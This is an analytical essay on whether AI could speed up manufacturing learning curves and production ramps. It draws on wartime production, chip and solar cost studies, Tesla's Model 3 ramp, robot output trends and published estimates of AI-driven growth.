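In an existing plant, it would take longer to tell a one-time gain from a lastingly faster rate. A one-time gain also makes the curve steeper for a while, so a large fall in unit cost during the first doubling of cumulative output is weak evidence of a lasting change. The difference becomes clear in the third doubling, when unit cost falls by 23% with tenfold learning efficiency (a one-time gain) and by 36% with a doubled exponent (a lastingly faster rate). If cumulative output doubles every two years, the third doubling is complete after about six years.

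Existing companies could also provide evidence. If two carmakers building similar cars had different slopes over many doublings, rather than just one or two, that would suggest that the ability to learn affects the exponent. But such comparisons have problems. A company whose costs fall quickly wins more orders, so its output grows faster. A latecomer that copies its rivals has more experience than its own output suggests, which makes its curve look too steep.

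The rocket data show that a measured slope can change. Terzi and Nicoli found a learning rate of 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards, and they link the difference to private companies and international cooperation. The rise is weak evidence that better-motivated organisations have steeper curves, because annual payload grew by only 4% a year from 2000 to 2019. Each doubling of the cumulative total therefore took many years and included the progress made in electronics, materials and design during that time, as with neoprene. The learning rate within rocket families rose much less, from about 6% over the whole period to 8% since the Cold War.

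Industry-wide prices are too noisy to settle the question soon. Lafond and colleagues show that even if Wright's law is exactly right and future output is known, the typical error of a forecast is about

σ · √(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical yearly deviation from the curve, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. For solar modules, σ is about 15% and m is 40, so a ten-year price forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 1.7. If AI made learning about solar modules ten times as efficient at the start of those ten years, the price would end up 58% below the old forecast, compared with 70% below if the exponent doubled instead. These two prices differ by a factor of only 1.4, which is less than the typical forecast error.

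A plant's internal records could distinguish between the explanations sooner. Engineers could count how many test rounds or cells they need for each 10% cut in scrap, and keep counting as the plant upgrades its AI model. If one plant kept an old model while a similar plant upgraded, the difference between them would show how much of the gain came from better AI. Engineers could also check whether the exponent had changed at the plant with the old model.

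## Wartime production drives

Governments at war have sometimes given manufacturers more orders than they could fill, money for new plants, and priority access to engineers and materials. The delays that remained in those drives were probably not due to a lack of customers or funding. The orders also help separate cause from effect in experience curves, since they had little to do with cost.

According to *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (2024), the total weight of aircraft made in the United States each year rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944. Airframe makers employed 16 times as many people in 1943 (939,000) as in 1940 (59,000), and floor space in engine plants grew 44-fold by the end of the Second World War. Dividing 64 by 16 suggests that output per worker rose about fourfold. The dates don't quite match, and new machinery contributed to the gain, but additional workers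 and factories seem to have mattered more than better methods.

### Growth before and after the shock

In their study of robot production, Denain and Rivière compared how fast the output of six war goods grew before and after demand jumped. They give growth as a yearly multiplier, so 1.25 means output grew 25% a year. The last column below is the multiplier after the jump divided by the one before it.

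| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

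Denain and Rivière sum up the most comparable cases as an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 times, and the effect compounds. American fighter production went from a pace that would have doubled it in about three years to doubling every eight months, which over three years means a 22-fold increase.

Very different changes in production can have the same acceleration. Shells and American tanks both have an acceleration of 1.7, but shell production went from no growth to doubling every 16 months, while tank production went from doubling every nine months to doubling in less than six. Applying the range to a new product therefore requires a reliable figure for how fast its output was growing beforehand.

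Synthetic rubber lies far outside the range because the United States had almost no such industry when Japan's advance cut it off from the rubber plantations of South-East Asia. When output is close to zero, a single new plant can multiply it. A yearly multiplier of 4.65 would raise output more than 450-fold over four years, which is impossible for an industry that already has hundreds of plants. Rubber is also the table's best example of delay, because the industry took four years to build even with massive government funding. AI might have helped chemists choose a process and engineers design the plants, but the four-year figure doesn't separate the time spent on such work from the time spent on construction.

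Drones fall below the range, with an acceleration of only 1.2, although their makers faced fewer physical delays. A product simple enough to assemble on a workbench doesn't have to wait the months or years it takes to build a factory. Ukrainian production started in small workshops, without traditional factories, and passed two million drones a year. The acceleration may be low because the table counts drones worldwide, so steadier production elsewhere dilutes the Ukrainian surge.

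All six rows measure output, so they don't show how much the methods improved. For example, car makers who converted their factories to military vehicles raised tank production even where each tank took as many hours to build as before.

### Liberty ships

Hours of labour per unit are a better guide to methods, and the best-known record of them comes from the Liberty ships. American yards built more than 2,700 of these plain cargo vessels between 1941 and 1945. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took about eight months. The average later fell to about six weeks, and in November 1942 one yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel. That record was partly a stunt, because crews had put together large sections of the ship beforehand and the five days counted only its time on the slipway.

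Economists long treated these ships as a model case of learning by doing. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) traces how that view changed. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to what workers and yards had learned from building them. In 2001 Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment and concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated the learning, because most of the gain in labour productivity came from added capital, such as cranes and welding gear.

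Researchers can easily mistake added capital for learning. Suppose a yard doubles the equipment behind each worker, and output per worker is proportional to equipment per worker raised to the power of 0.3, a typical value in economic models. Each worker then produces 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as much, and the labor hours per ship fall by 19%. If the yard's cumulative output doubles over the same period, a researcher who ignores the equipment will find a learning rate of 19%, even though the entire gain came from the equipment.

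Thompson also found that the yards gained some of their speed by lowering quality. Some welded hulls cracked, which a count of labour hours per ship doesn't reflect. A factory owner who uses AI to raise output could misread the results in the same way by counting units without checking how long they last.

The improvement that remains after these corrections may still have been valuable. A 1945 study by Searle found that the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between ship types within a yard, which suggests that management made a difference. Researchers disagree about how much the yards learned from each other. One study found only mild effects, while a later one found that they could be quite important, depending on how it measured experience. If the better yards' methods spread slowly, an AI system with access to every yard's records could have spread them sooner, though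 it could not have supplied the yards' cranes.

### The B-24 at Willow Run

Ford Motor Company built the Willow Run plant, near Detroit, to make B-24 Liberator bombers by the methods it used for cars. Charles Sorensen, a Ford executive, promised a plane every hour. Bulldozers began clearing the site in 1941, and the plant had produced its first bomber by May 1942. But SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* gives its total for that year as only 56 complete planes, and its output in January 1943 as 37. Critics called the plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943, and Ford's explanations did not impress him.

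By April 1944 the plant had reached Sorensen's target. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, The Henry Ford museum's history of the site, two nine-hour shifts working six days a week built 453 bombers in 468 hours. Monthly output had grown 12-fold in 15 months, doubling about every four months.

The museum's history attributes much of the slow start to design changes. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept altering the B-24, and each alteration required slow and expensive changes to the assembly line. Boeing's B-17 bomber faced less disruption. Lafond and colleagues note that its design was frozen after 134 of the 6,981 planes, and that later changes were small ones to accommodate new weapons. More generally, factories made aircraft to a fixed design and sent them to separate centres, which fitted the weapons that changed most often. In terms of the complexity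 model, this cut the links between the weapons and the production line.

Ford also improved its methods. A B-24 contained more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes, so Ford replaced some riveted assemblies with single castings. It also switched from soft metal to hard steel for the dies that pressed the aluminium parts. Many people thought steel would damage the aluminium, but it didn't, and the steel dies were more precise and lasted longer. An AI system could have suggested both changes early, since neither required finding an unknown cause. Ford would still have had to make the castings and dies, and to convince the doubters with actual parts.

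Faster-thinking AI could have redrawn the tooling for each design change in hours. But it could also have caused more interruptions to the line by helping the designers propose more improvements to the bomber, unless somebody had also saved the changes up or redesigned the tooling to tolerate them.

The delay used up a large part of the plant's useful life. Willow Run reached its target rate 14 months before its last bomber left the line on 28 June 1945. In September 1944, Ford was planning to raise output to 650 planes a month when the government cut its orders because it needed the more advanced B-29, which other plants made, for the war against Japan. In total, Willow Run produced 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits of parts.

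### Separating experience from the passage of time

Lafond and colleagues treat the whole American war effort as a natural experiment to estimate how much of the fall in cost came from production itself, which can't be established from single plants. Battlefield needs, more than cost, decided what factories made. In 1940 officials used 12 criteria, including price, to award contracts. By March 1942 they used three: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.

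The war also weakened the usual link between experience and time, because production rose steeply, levelled off and then dropped. Ford's M-20 armoured car went into production in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had fallen sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car fell throughout, which suggests that the current rate of output was not the cause. But this case alone can't show whether the cause was experience or time, because both were still increasing.

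To tell them apart, Lafond and colleagues use a version of Wright's law with an extra term:

C = C0 · X^(−b) · e^(−at)

As before, X is cumulative output, and b measures the effect of experience. The new parameter a is the rate at which cost falls with time t, whatever the factory makes. It covers advances from outside, such as better machine tools or knowledge from other industries. From one month to the next, the change in the logarithm of cost is

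Δlog C = −a − b · Δlog X

If cost falls much faster in months when X grows quickly, b must be large. If it falls at the same pace however quickly X grows, the decline is due to a.

They applied this to three datasets. The first includes 124 series on aircraft, 23 from Ford's archive and 5 on ships. For the second, they matched monthly production figures with costs from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The learning rates below are converted from their estimates of b.

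| Data | Measure of cost | Average fall per month | Share due to time | Learning rate, allowing for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series, mostly aircraft | Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 33% | 14% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost at an early and a late date | 0.8% | 60% | 4% |
| Seven branches of the armed forces | Index of contract prices | 0.8% | 54% | 7% |

In the first row, for example, cumulative output grew by about 20% a month, and b was 0.217. Experience accounts for 0.217 × 20, or about 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall, and time for the other 2.2. Taking the three sets together, Lafond and colleagues credit experience and time about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also reports "roughly similar proportions".

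These learning rates are below the 20% used for the battery plant, so making learning more efficient would lower costs by less. In the earlier calculation, making learning ten times as efficient eventually lowered the plant's cost by 52%. With the wartime values of b, the same improvement lowers it by 39%, 12% or 22%. AI would have to achieve any further reduction through the causes of the time trend, by speeding up the work of toolmakers, materials suppliers and researchers elsewhere.

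Even the experience half may not be learning in the ordinary sense. It includes anything that grows with a product's output, such as research on that product or new equipment for the line, and Lafond and colleagues say they can't separate these effects with their data. The first row is the most vulnerable because its costs are labour hours, so added machinery can look like learning, as it did with the Liberty ships.

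The split is also uncertain. For most products, nobody knows how many units factories had made before the war, so Lafond and colleagues estimated it by category in the second and third sets. They estimated that aircraft makers had built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they credited every model with earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. Different assumptions often gave time a larger share, but only implausible ones raised it above about 70%. The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include their main estimate.

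In all three sets, a factory's current monthly output has almost no effect on cost once the calculation allows for experience and time, so economies of scale were probably not the only reason costs fell during the war. Incentives don't explain the fall well either. The government renegotiated contracts afterwards to leave a "fair profit", usually 5% to 13%, so a company had limited reason to cut its costs, though it could still hope that good performance would win more orders.

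### Pressure and disruption

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) offers another explanation for the gains. It uses shifts in demand between aircraft with different strategic roles to estimate how extra orders affected individual production lines. Productivity rose mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, bought more parts from other firms and reduced absenteeism.

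If a plant finds such improvements only when it has no spare capacity, some of them were probably available earlier. An AI system that reviewed the plant's work every day might find them without the pressure of a war. This would be a one-time gain, like the savings that engineers at the battery plant had overlooked. But pressure also gives managers a reason to act on advice, and the weaving firms near Mumbai did not adopt most of the recommended practices when they received only advice.

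The war years look much worse for manufacturing as a whole. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* finds that total factor productivity fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, or about a tenth in total. It argues that the emphasis on learning by doing has hidden the harm done by the war's sudden changes.

Both findings can be true, because hours per bomber can fall month after month while a company that used to make cars efficiently is still making bombers inefficiently. At a learning rate of 14%, a plant whose new product initially needs twice as much labour, relative to its value, as the old one must double its cumulative output between four and five times to regain its earlier productivity. If AI leads companies to introduce new products much more often, their plants will spend more of their time at the start of the learning curve, when each unit takes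 the most labour. Average productivity could then fall even as each product improves faster than before.

### Markets without a war, and engineers with AI

The wartime figures may be too high for a peacetime boom. American defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the government could decide what each industry made. A robot company would have to outbid other buyers for factories, parts and skilled people. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how quickly could robots scale up* argues that not all car plants would convert, because people would still want cars and would pay more for them if fewer were on sale. But Denain and Rivière point out that robots able to do most manual work could be worth far more than any product in their table, so companies might raise more capital and try harder to remove each bottleneck.

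The same figures may be too low for AI, because human engineers and managers ran the wartime drives. Someone who replied to that LessWrong comment suggests starting from the wartime record and adjusting it upwards, perhaps fivefold, for superintelligence. The number is a guess, and its effect depends on what one multiplies. If the yearly multiplier for fighter planes rose from 2.8 to 14, production would double about every three months. If everything happened five times as fast, production would double about every seven weeks. Both doubling times are much shorter than the time it takes to build a car factory, even in China, so most of the adjustment would have to come from faster construction or existing plants.

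The war also tested the effect of adding engineers, which is slightly different from the effect of faster thinking. Governments could assign more engineers to work on many faults at once, but they could not make one engineer reach a decision ten times sooner. Where each decision had to wait for the one before, extra people would have helped little, and AI might help a great deal. Willow Run took about two years to get from its first bomber to its target rate. If half of that time was spent waiting for decisions and drawings, tenfold faster thinking would have cut the total to about 13 months. If only a fifth was spent waiting, the total would still have been almost 20 months.

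## Peacetime ramps in chips, solar panels, batteries, cars and robots

In peacetime a company decides for itself how many engineers to put on a new process, and it bears the cost of any delay. For memory chips that cost can be large, because prices fall steeply once several companies sell the same chip. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, estimated this cost for eight processes that made a type of memory chip first sold in 1989. They assumed that each wafer cost $1,000 to process, or about $15 a chip if every chip worked. At a yield of 80%, each working chip would cost 25% more. One early producer with a poor yield paid almost $14 more per chip than the best of the eight. Entering the market late generally cost more than starting with a poor yield, because latecomers missed the period of high prices.

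### Engineers and equipment in chip plants

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that yields rose through deliberate efforts to improve them, rather than automatically as plants made more chips. In an earlier version of the analysis, described by Appleyard and colleagues, defects fell faster when a plant put more engineering effort into experiments and problem-solving. This effort reduced "parametric" defects, which occur when a manufacturing step drifts outside its physical tolerances.

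This is fairly direct evidence that more engineers can speed up a ramp. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thinking alone, because the extra engineers also ran experiments. Introducing a new process drew engineers away from older processes in the same plant and disrupted learning there. AI could reduce this problem, since analysing one process's data need not take attention away from another's. But experiments would still compete with production for machines.

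Appleyard and colleagues also followed two companies, under invented names, as they developed a new process. One, called Supreme Technologies, attempted a memory-chip process of more than 100 steps. About 90% of the steps were new, compared with a typical 50% to 55%. The company planned to have the process running in its development plant within two years, but took about three.

Some of the delay was physical. The development plant had only one of each of several critical machines, which slowed trial batches. It also sent chips abroad for packaging, where the small test batches got low priority. The development team considered these long cycle times a critical impediment. Other delays came from decisions. Well into the second year, the company had not settled the size of the chip's memory cells, and engineers had to study the trade-offs of each option. The company also changed which factory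 would receive the process, and the new factory used wafers of a different diameter. AI could have done the trade-off studies quickly, but the marketing and engineering departments would still have had to agree on a cell size.

The other company, Multiplex Electronics, tried to keep at least 70% of its steps and equipment from one generation to the next. It made each new chip on a mostly familiar process, then introduced the less familiar steps later, on a smaller version of a chip it already understood. It also developed processes in a plant large enough for commercial production. When it handed a process over, its development plant was making up to seven times as many wafers a week as Supreme's. The larger scale prevented many of the equipment shortages that had slowed Supreme, and exposed faults that appear only at high volume. Multiplex made learning easier by changing fewer things at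 once and buying more machines, which a company can do without its engineers thinking any better.

### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and many others, began volume production with its newest process, N2, in the last quarter of 2025 (Jacobs, *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*). N2 is TSMC's first process to use nanosheet transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel that carries it. The company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the yield as "good" and predicted a faster ramp in 2026, but without a percentage, the yield can't be compared with those of earlier processes.

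TSMC aims to produce 140,000 2 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to PurePC's *TSMC osiągnie miesięcznie 140 000 wafli w litografii 2 nm*, which cites the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. The previous generation took three years to approach 160,000. If TSMC meets the target, its monthly capacity will have grown about 2.6 times as fast, by an average of 11,700 wafers each month compared with 4,400. One plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month by July 2026, according to Sohail's *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (2026).

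The faster growth doesn't require faster learning, because TSMC is building three plants just for N2 and demand is unusually strong. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, reports that customers have sent TSMC four times as many finished designs for N2 as they had for the previous generation at the same stage. To show that engineers were also learning faster, TSMC would have to publish how quickly defects fell in each generation.

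### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 41% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. It fell by about 6.8% a year in the chip industry, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

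The industry therefore increased its research effort 18-fold, and the pace of improvement stayed steady. At the later productivity, a research effort the size of the one in the early 1970s would need about 36 years for one doubling. So the extra researchers mattered, but they were offsetting the growing difficulty of the problem.

This suggests that AI could speed up progress a lot, but only temporarily. A fall of 6.8% a year means that each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last. Suppose AI made the whole research effort ten times as effective overnight, and the effort then stayed constant. The next doubling would take about ten weeks instead of two years. Each later doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before, so after 16 or 17 doublings, or about 12 years, a doubling would again take two years.

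That calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that experiments speed up as well as thinking, and it leaves out physical limits. Sixteen doublings would shrink a transistor's length and width about 250-fold, to roughly the size of an atom, unless engineers stacked transistors in many layers. Progress on this measure may already be slowing. Jacobs reports that N2 fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area than N3E, a version of the previous generation, in designs that mix several kinds of circuit.

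The history is also an imperfect guide to AI, because hiring 18 times as many people does not make any of them think faster, and some of them probably duplicated each other's work. An AI system that shares every result immediately might waste less effort, but it would have just as few improvements left to find.

### What made solar modules cheaper

Solar modules became cheaper for over three decades while their makers did more research and built more factories. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) estimate that modules cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. The cost fell by 96% in total, or about 10% a year.

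To find the causes, they wrote an equation for the cost. In simplified form it is

Cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

Plant costs consist of labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, and they fall per module as plants get bigger. Kavlak and colleagues tracked how each quantity changed between dates to estimate how much it contributed to the fall in module cost. They then attributed each change to research, economies of scale, learning by doing or other causes.

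| What changed, 1980 to 2012 | Share of the fall in cost | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2% | 23% | Research |
| Other materials became cheaper per unit of area | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Silicon fell from $126 to $26 a kilogram | 16% | Mostly advances in the chip industry |
| Wafers became thinner and less silicon went to waste | 14% | Research |
| Wafers grew from 90 to 243 square centimetres | 11% | Research |
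| A typical plant's yearly output rose from 1 to 1,000 megawatts | 11% | Scale |
| Yield rose from 75% to 95% | 7% | Learning by doing |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a rise in the underlying level of plant costs offset about 4% of the fall.

Higher yield accounts for a small share of the fall in cost. Going from 75% to 95% lowers the cost by 21% on its own, but the other changes together lowered it much more. Perfect yield would cut the 2012 cost by only another 5%, so an AI system that did nothing but find faults on a mature solar line would soon run out of useful work.

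The cost fell faster in the second period, by 11% a year from 2001 compared with 9% before. The study attributes about five percentage points of the yearly fall to research in both periods, so the acceleration came from bigger factories. Typical plants became 75 times as large, and the contribution of economies of scale rose from less than two points a year to more than five.

### What made lithium-ion cells cheaper

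In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the same method to cylindrical battery cells. They found that the cost per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity fell from about $810 for typical cells from 1995–2000 to $210 for those from 2010–2015, a drop of 74%, or about 9% a year over 15 years.

Fitting more charge into a cell of the same size accounted for 38% of the fall in cost, more than any other cause. The capacity of the cathode, one of the cell's two electrodes, rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours. The casing, labour and machine time therefore cost less per unit of energy, even if they cost the same per cell. Cheaper cathode materials contributed another 18%. Costs also fell because typical plants grew from making 27 million cells a year to 120 million.

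| Share of the fall in cost | Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other causes | 12% | 14% |

Research, which faster thinking affects most directly, has the largest share in both columns, but that share includes physical testing. Both studies count any change that needed a laboratory, a pilot line or an experimental production run as research. A new cathode material therefore counts entirely as research, including the months spent making and ageing test cells. More than 90% of the research share for batteries came from chemistry and materials science, where physical tests are hard to avoid.

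If AI had made research 1.56 times as fast and changed nothing else, the cost of solar modules would have fallen roughly 1.33 times as fast (0.59 × 1.56 + 0.41), and the cost of battery cells roughly 1.30 times as fast. The 1.56 comes from the battery plant's test rounds with tenfold faster thinking. Lower prices would also have increased sales, which could have brought economies of scale sooner.

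Much of the research improved the product rather than the way factories made it. A cell with a better cathode can be cheaper per kilowatt-hour even if the plant runs as before. The research share therefore overstates what AI could save the owner of an existing plant, who has to make a fixed design.

The shares for learning by doing are smaller than the wartime share for experience, which was about half of the fall in cost, but they also cover less. The wartime share included anything that grows with output, whereas Kavlak and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues count only small improvements from routine production. Kavlak and colleagues credit market growth with about 60% of the fall in solar costs when they add private research, scale and learning by doing together. That figure assumes companies were responsible for half of the gains from research.

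Dividing the improvement among its causes also takes judgment. Ziegler and colleagues had few reliable figures for battery yields, and they split the fall in cathode prices equally between research, scale and other causes because they lacked the data to separate them. They tried many other ways of assigning the causes, and research nearly always remained the largest. Ziegler told MIT News that much of the research investment came after lithium-ion cells were already on sale, when some analysts thought research mattered less. Faster research can therefore still improve a product a lot after its factories are running.

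### The Tesla Model 3

A ramp can also fail because a company automates too much too soon. Tesla delivered its first Model 3 electric cars in July 2017 and planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of the year. In the last seven working days of December it made 793. It reported making 2,020 in the last week of March 2018 and 5,031 in the last week of June. It reached its target six months late, although weekly output had doubled about every ten weeks since December.

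Much of the delay came from machines that were supposed to replace people. An automated line for assembling battery modules at Tesla's Nevada battery factory did not work properly, so workers assembled modules partly by hand while Tesla rewrote the line's software and rebuilt part of its equipment. At its California car factory, Tesla tore out a complicated conveyor system and set up another, less automated assembly line in a large tent. Elon Musk, the chief executive, admitted in April 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake.

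One of the robots placed fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs, but it often failed to pick them up. Tesla's engineers spent time trying to fix the robot before anyone found out what the mats were for. The mats were meant to reduce noise, but the engineers heard no difference when they compared cars with and without them. Tesla then removed the mats and the robot's task.

Faster thinking could have helped with several of these problems. AI could have rewritten the software much sooner, and an AI system that questioned the purpose of every part might have singled out the mats before Tesla bought a robot to handle them. But engineers would still have had to listen to the cars, and fitters would still have had to remove the conveyors. AI might also have made the original mistake more tempting, because it makes elaborate automation easier to design.

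### Robots

Robot types are at very different stages of growth. Denain and Rivière estimate how many of each type were made worldwide in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
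| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would pass 60 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière advise against relying on that trend, partly because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most current humanoids also can't do much useful work, so customers buy them mainly for research or marketing, a limited market. Still, they consider the trend some evidence of future growth, since humanoid output is growing faster than that of many products at a similar stage. Makers have also had little reason so far to invest in highly automated lines.

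A shortage of parts would interrupt the trend well before 2031. A humanoid needs reducers, which are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in the estimate uses six, so there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else buys any. At the current doubling time, humanoid makers would need all 3 million in about two and a half years. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028. Reducers need far less precision than chips and no clean rooms, so companies can add capacity fairly easily.

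None of the figures in the table measures improvement in methods. The prices of four-legged robots are a slight sign of it, because Chinese makers charge over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics. Part of that gap may come from simpler designs, lower wages and thinner profit margins. Methods for making humanoids are still at an early stage. Agility Robotics hopes its American plant will make 10,000 a year, but the plant currently makes between 150 and 500.

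### Whether more engineers or better tools made ramps faster

Defects in individual chip processes fell faster with more engineering effort, yet an 18-fold increase in researchers only kept Moore's law at its old pace. These findings are compatible. A new process has many faults that engineers know how to investigate, so more effort helps them find those faults sooner. Once they have fixed them, the next generation of chips brings harder problems.

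There is less evidence on better models and software. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery linked significant advances in the chip industry's design and manufacturing to its use of computing. But chip companies were also buying better machines and hiring more researchers, so it isn't clear how much the computers contributed. The solar record is less encouraging, because research lowered the cost of modules by about the same percentage each year in both periods, even though computers became thousands of times faster between 1980 and 2012. Without faster computers, research might have contributed less to lowering costs over time, as research productivity fell in chips.

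Being close to the factory helped in several of these industries. Hatch and Mowery found that chip processes did better when the company developed them near the plant that would use them and with the same equipment. In China, companies that make reducers are near the robot makers they supply, and Denain and Rivière think this lets them improve their products far faster than Japanese competitors whose suppliers and customers are spread out. AI could make up for some of the distance by passing on measurements and observations immediately. It would not shorten the time parts spend in transit, which was one of Supreme's problems.

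Tesla had the fastest growth of these cases, with weekly output doubling every ten weeks. Most of the factory already existed, and the main task was to find out why it wasn't working and fix it. Faster diagnosis is especially valuable here because each repair puts expensive idle equipment to use. But the growth ends when the line reaches its designed rate. To go much beyond that, the company has to improve the design or build another line.

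## Estimates of the overall speed-up compared

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add only about 1% to American GDP over a decade. The two estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Acemoglu estimated how much AI would save on tasks that people already do, while Binder estimates how fast factories could build more factories if they needed no workers. Other estimates concern how fast research could improve production methods, which is closest to process improvement.

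*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, distinguishes AI that automates production from AI that automates research. Suppose machines do all the work, and every $1 million worth of them makes $600,000 worth of new machines a year, net of repairs. If the new machines start work at once, the stock doubles about every 14 months. It never doubles faster, because the new machines are no better than the old ones. Automated research could raise that $600,000 output, so growth could accelerate, but only as fast as researchers find and test improvements.

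### Better use of existing plants

The largest estimate for existing plants is Forethought's roughly tenfold gain from AI-directed human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the note, multiply the factors of 2, 3 and 2 described earlier to get 12, which they round to 10. They say they are less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions.

The factor for more productive workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people in the same firm. In one, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the average. At three standard deviations, roughly the best worker in 740, the figure would be 1.6 times. A similar study gives 1.9. A factor of 2 therefore requires AI to make the average worker slightly more productive than the best in 740. Advice through a headset might do that for an inspector who looks for scratches, but it would do less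 for an operator whose output depends on the speed of a drying oven.

To estimate the gain from better organisations, Forethought uses the spread in productivity between firms. Raising an average firm by two standard deviations would put it ahead of about 98% of other firms and make it 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, depending on the study. But firms also differ in equipment, prices and location. Forethought uses two standard deviations instead of three partly because AI alone would improve equipment slowly. Productive firms may also employ better workers, whose effect the first factor already counts.

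Binder leaves this kind of gain out of his main figure, but the third part of his series adds it and estimates it at 12% to 15%, much less than Forethought's factor of 3. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Management, research, information technology and workers' education explain about a third of the spread between plants, and the series assumes that AI could close only that third. The same reasoning would reduce Forethought's factor to 3^(1/3), or 1.44.

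The last factor assumes that doubling the number of manual workers doubles output. If the machines stay the same and output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of 0.7, a typical value in economic models, doubling the workers raises output only 1.62 times. A plant that runs only one shift could gain more by putting the extra people on a night shift, while one that already runs round the clock might gain almost nothing.

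The cautious values below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Factor | Forethought | Cautious value | Assumption behind the cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.4 | Advice closes half of the gap |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.4 | AI can close a third of the gap |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.6 | The number of machines stays the same |
| Product | 12 | About 3 | |

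Without the additional workers, the cautious estimates multiply to about 2. Doubling the output of existing plants would still be a large gain, and Forethought argues for rounding up because AI might also find methods that no firm uses today. But this is a one-time gain, and Forethought has no direct evidence of how quickly it would arrive.

Acemoglu's method leads to a far smaller figure. He estimated that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, cutting the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity over the decade. Extra investment brings the rise in GDP to about 1%.

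The arithmetic is reasonable for small changes, but the inputs reflect the AI of 2023. Binder objects that the estimate in effect assumes AI's abilities will stay the same for ten years. If AI came to do 46% of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 23%. This would still leave out any effect of AI on research or the supply of robots.

Comparing a percentage of GDP with a multiple of physical output is also risky. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, Trammell cautions against treating real GDP as a quantity. Statisticians weight goods by their prices. If battery output rises tenfold and the price falls by 95%, people spend half as much on batteries as before, so batteries count for less in later growth figures.

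### Copying plants with known methods

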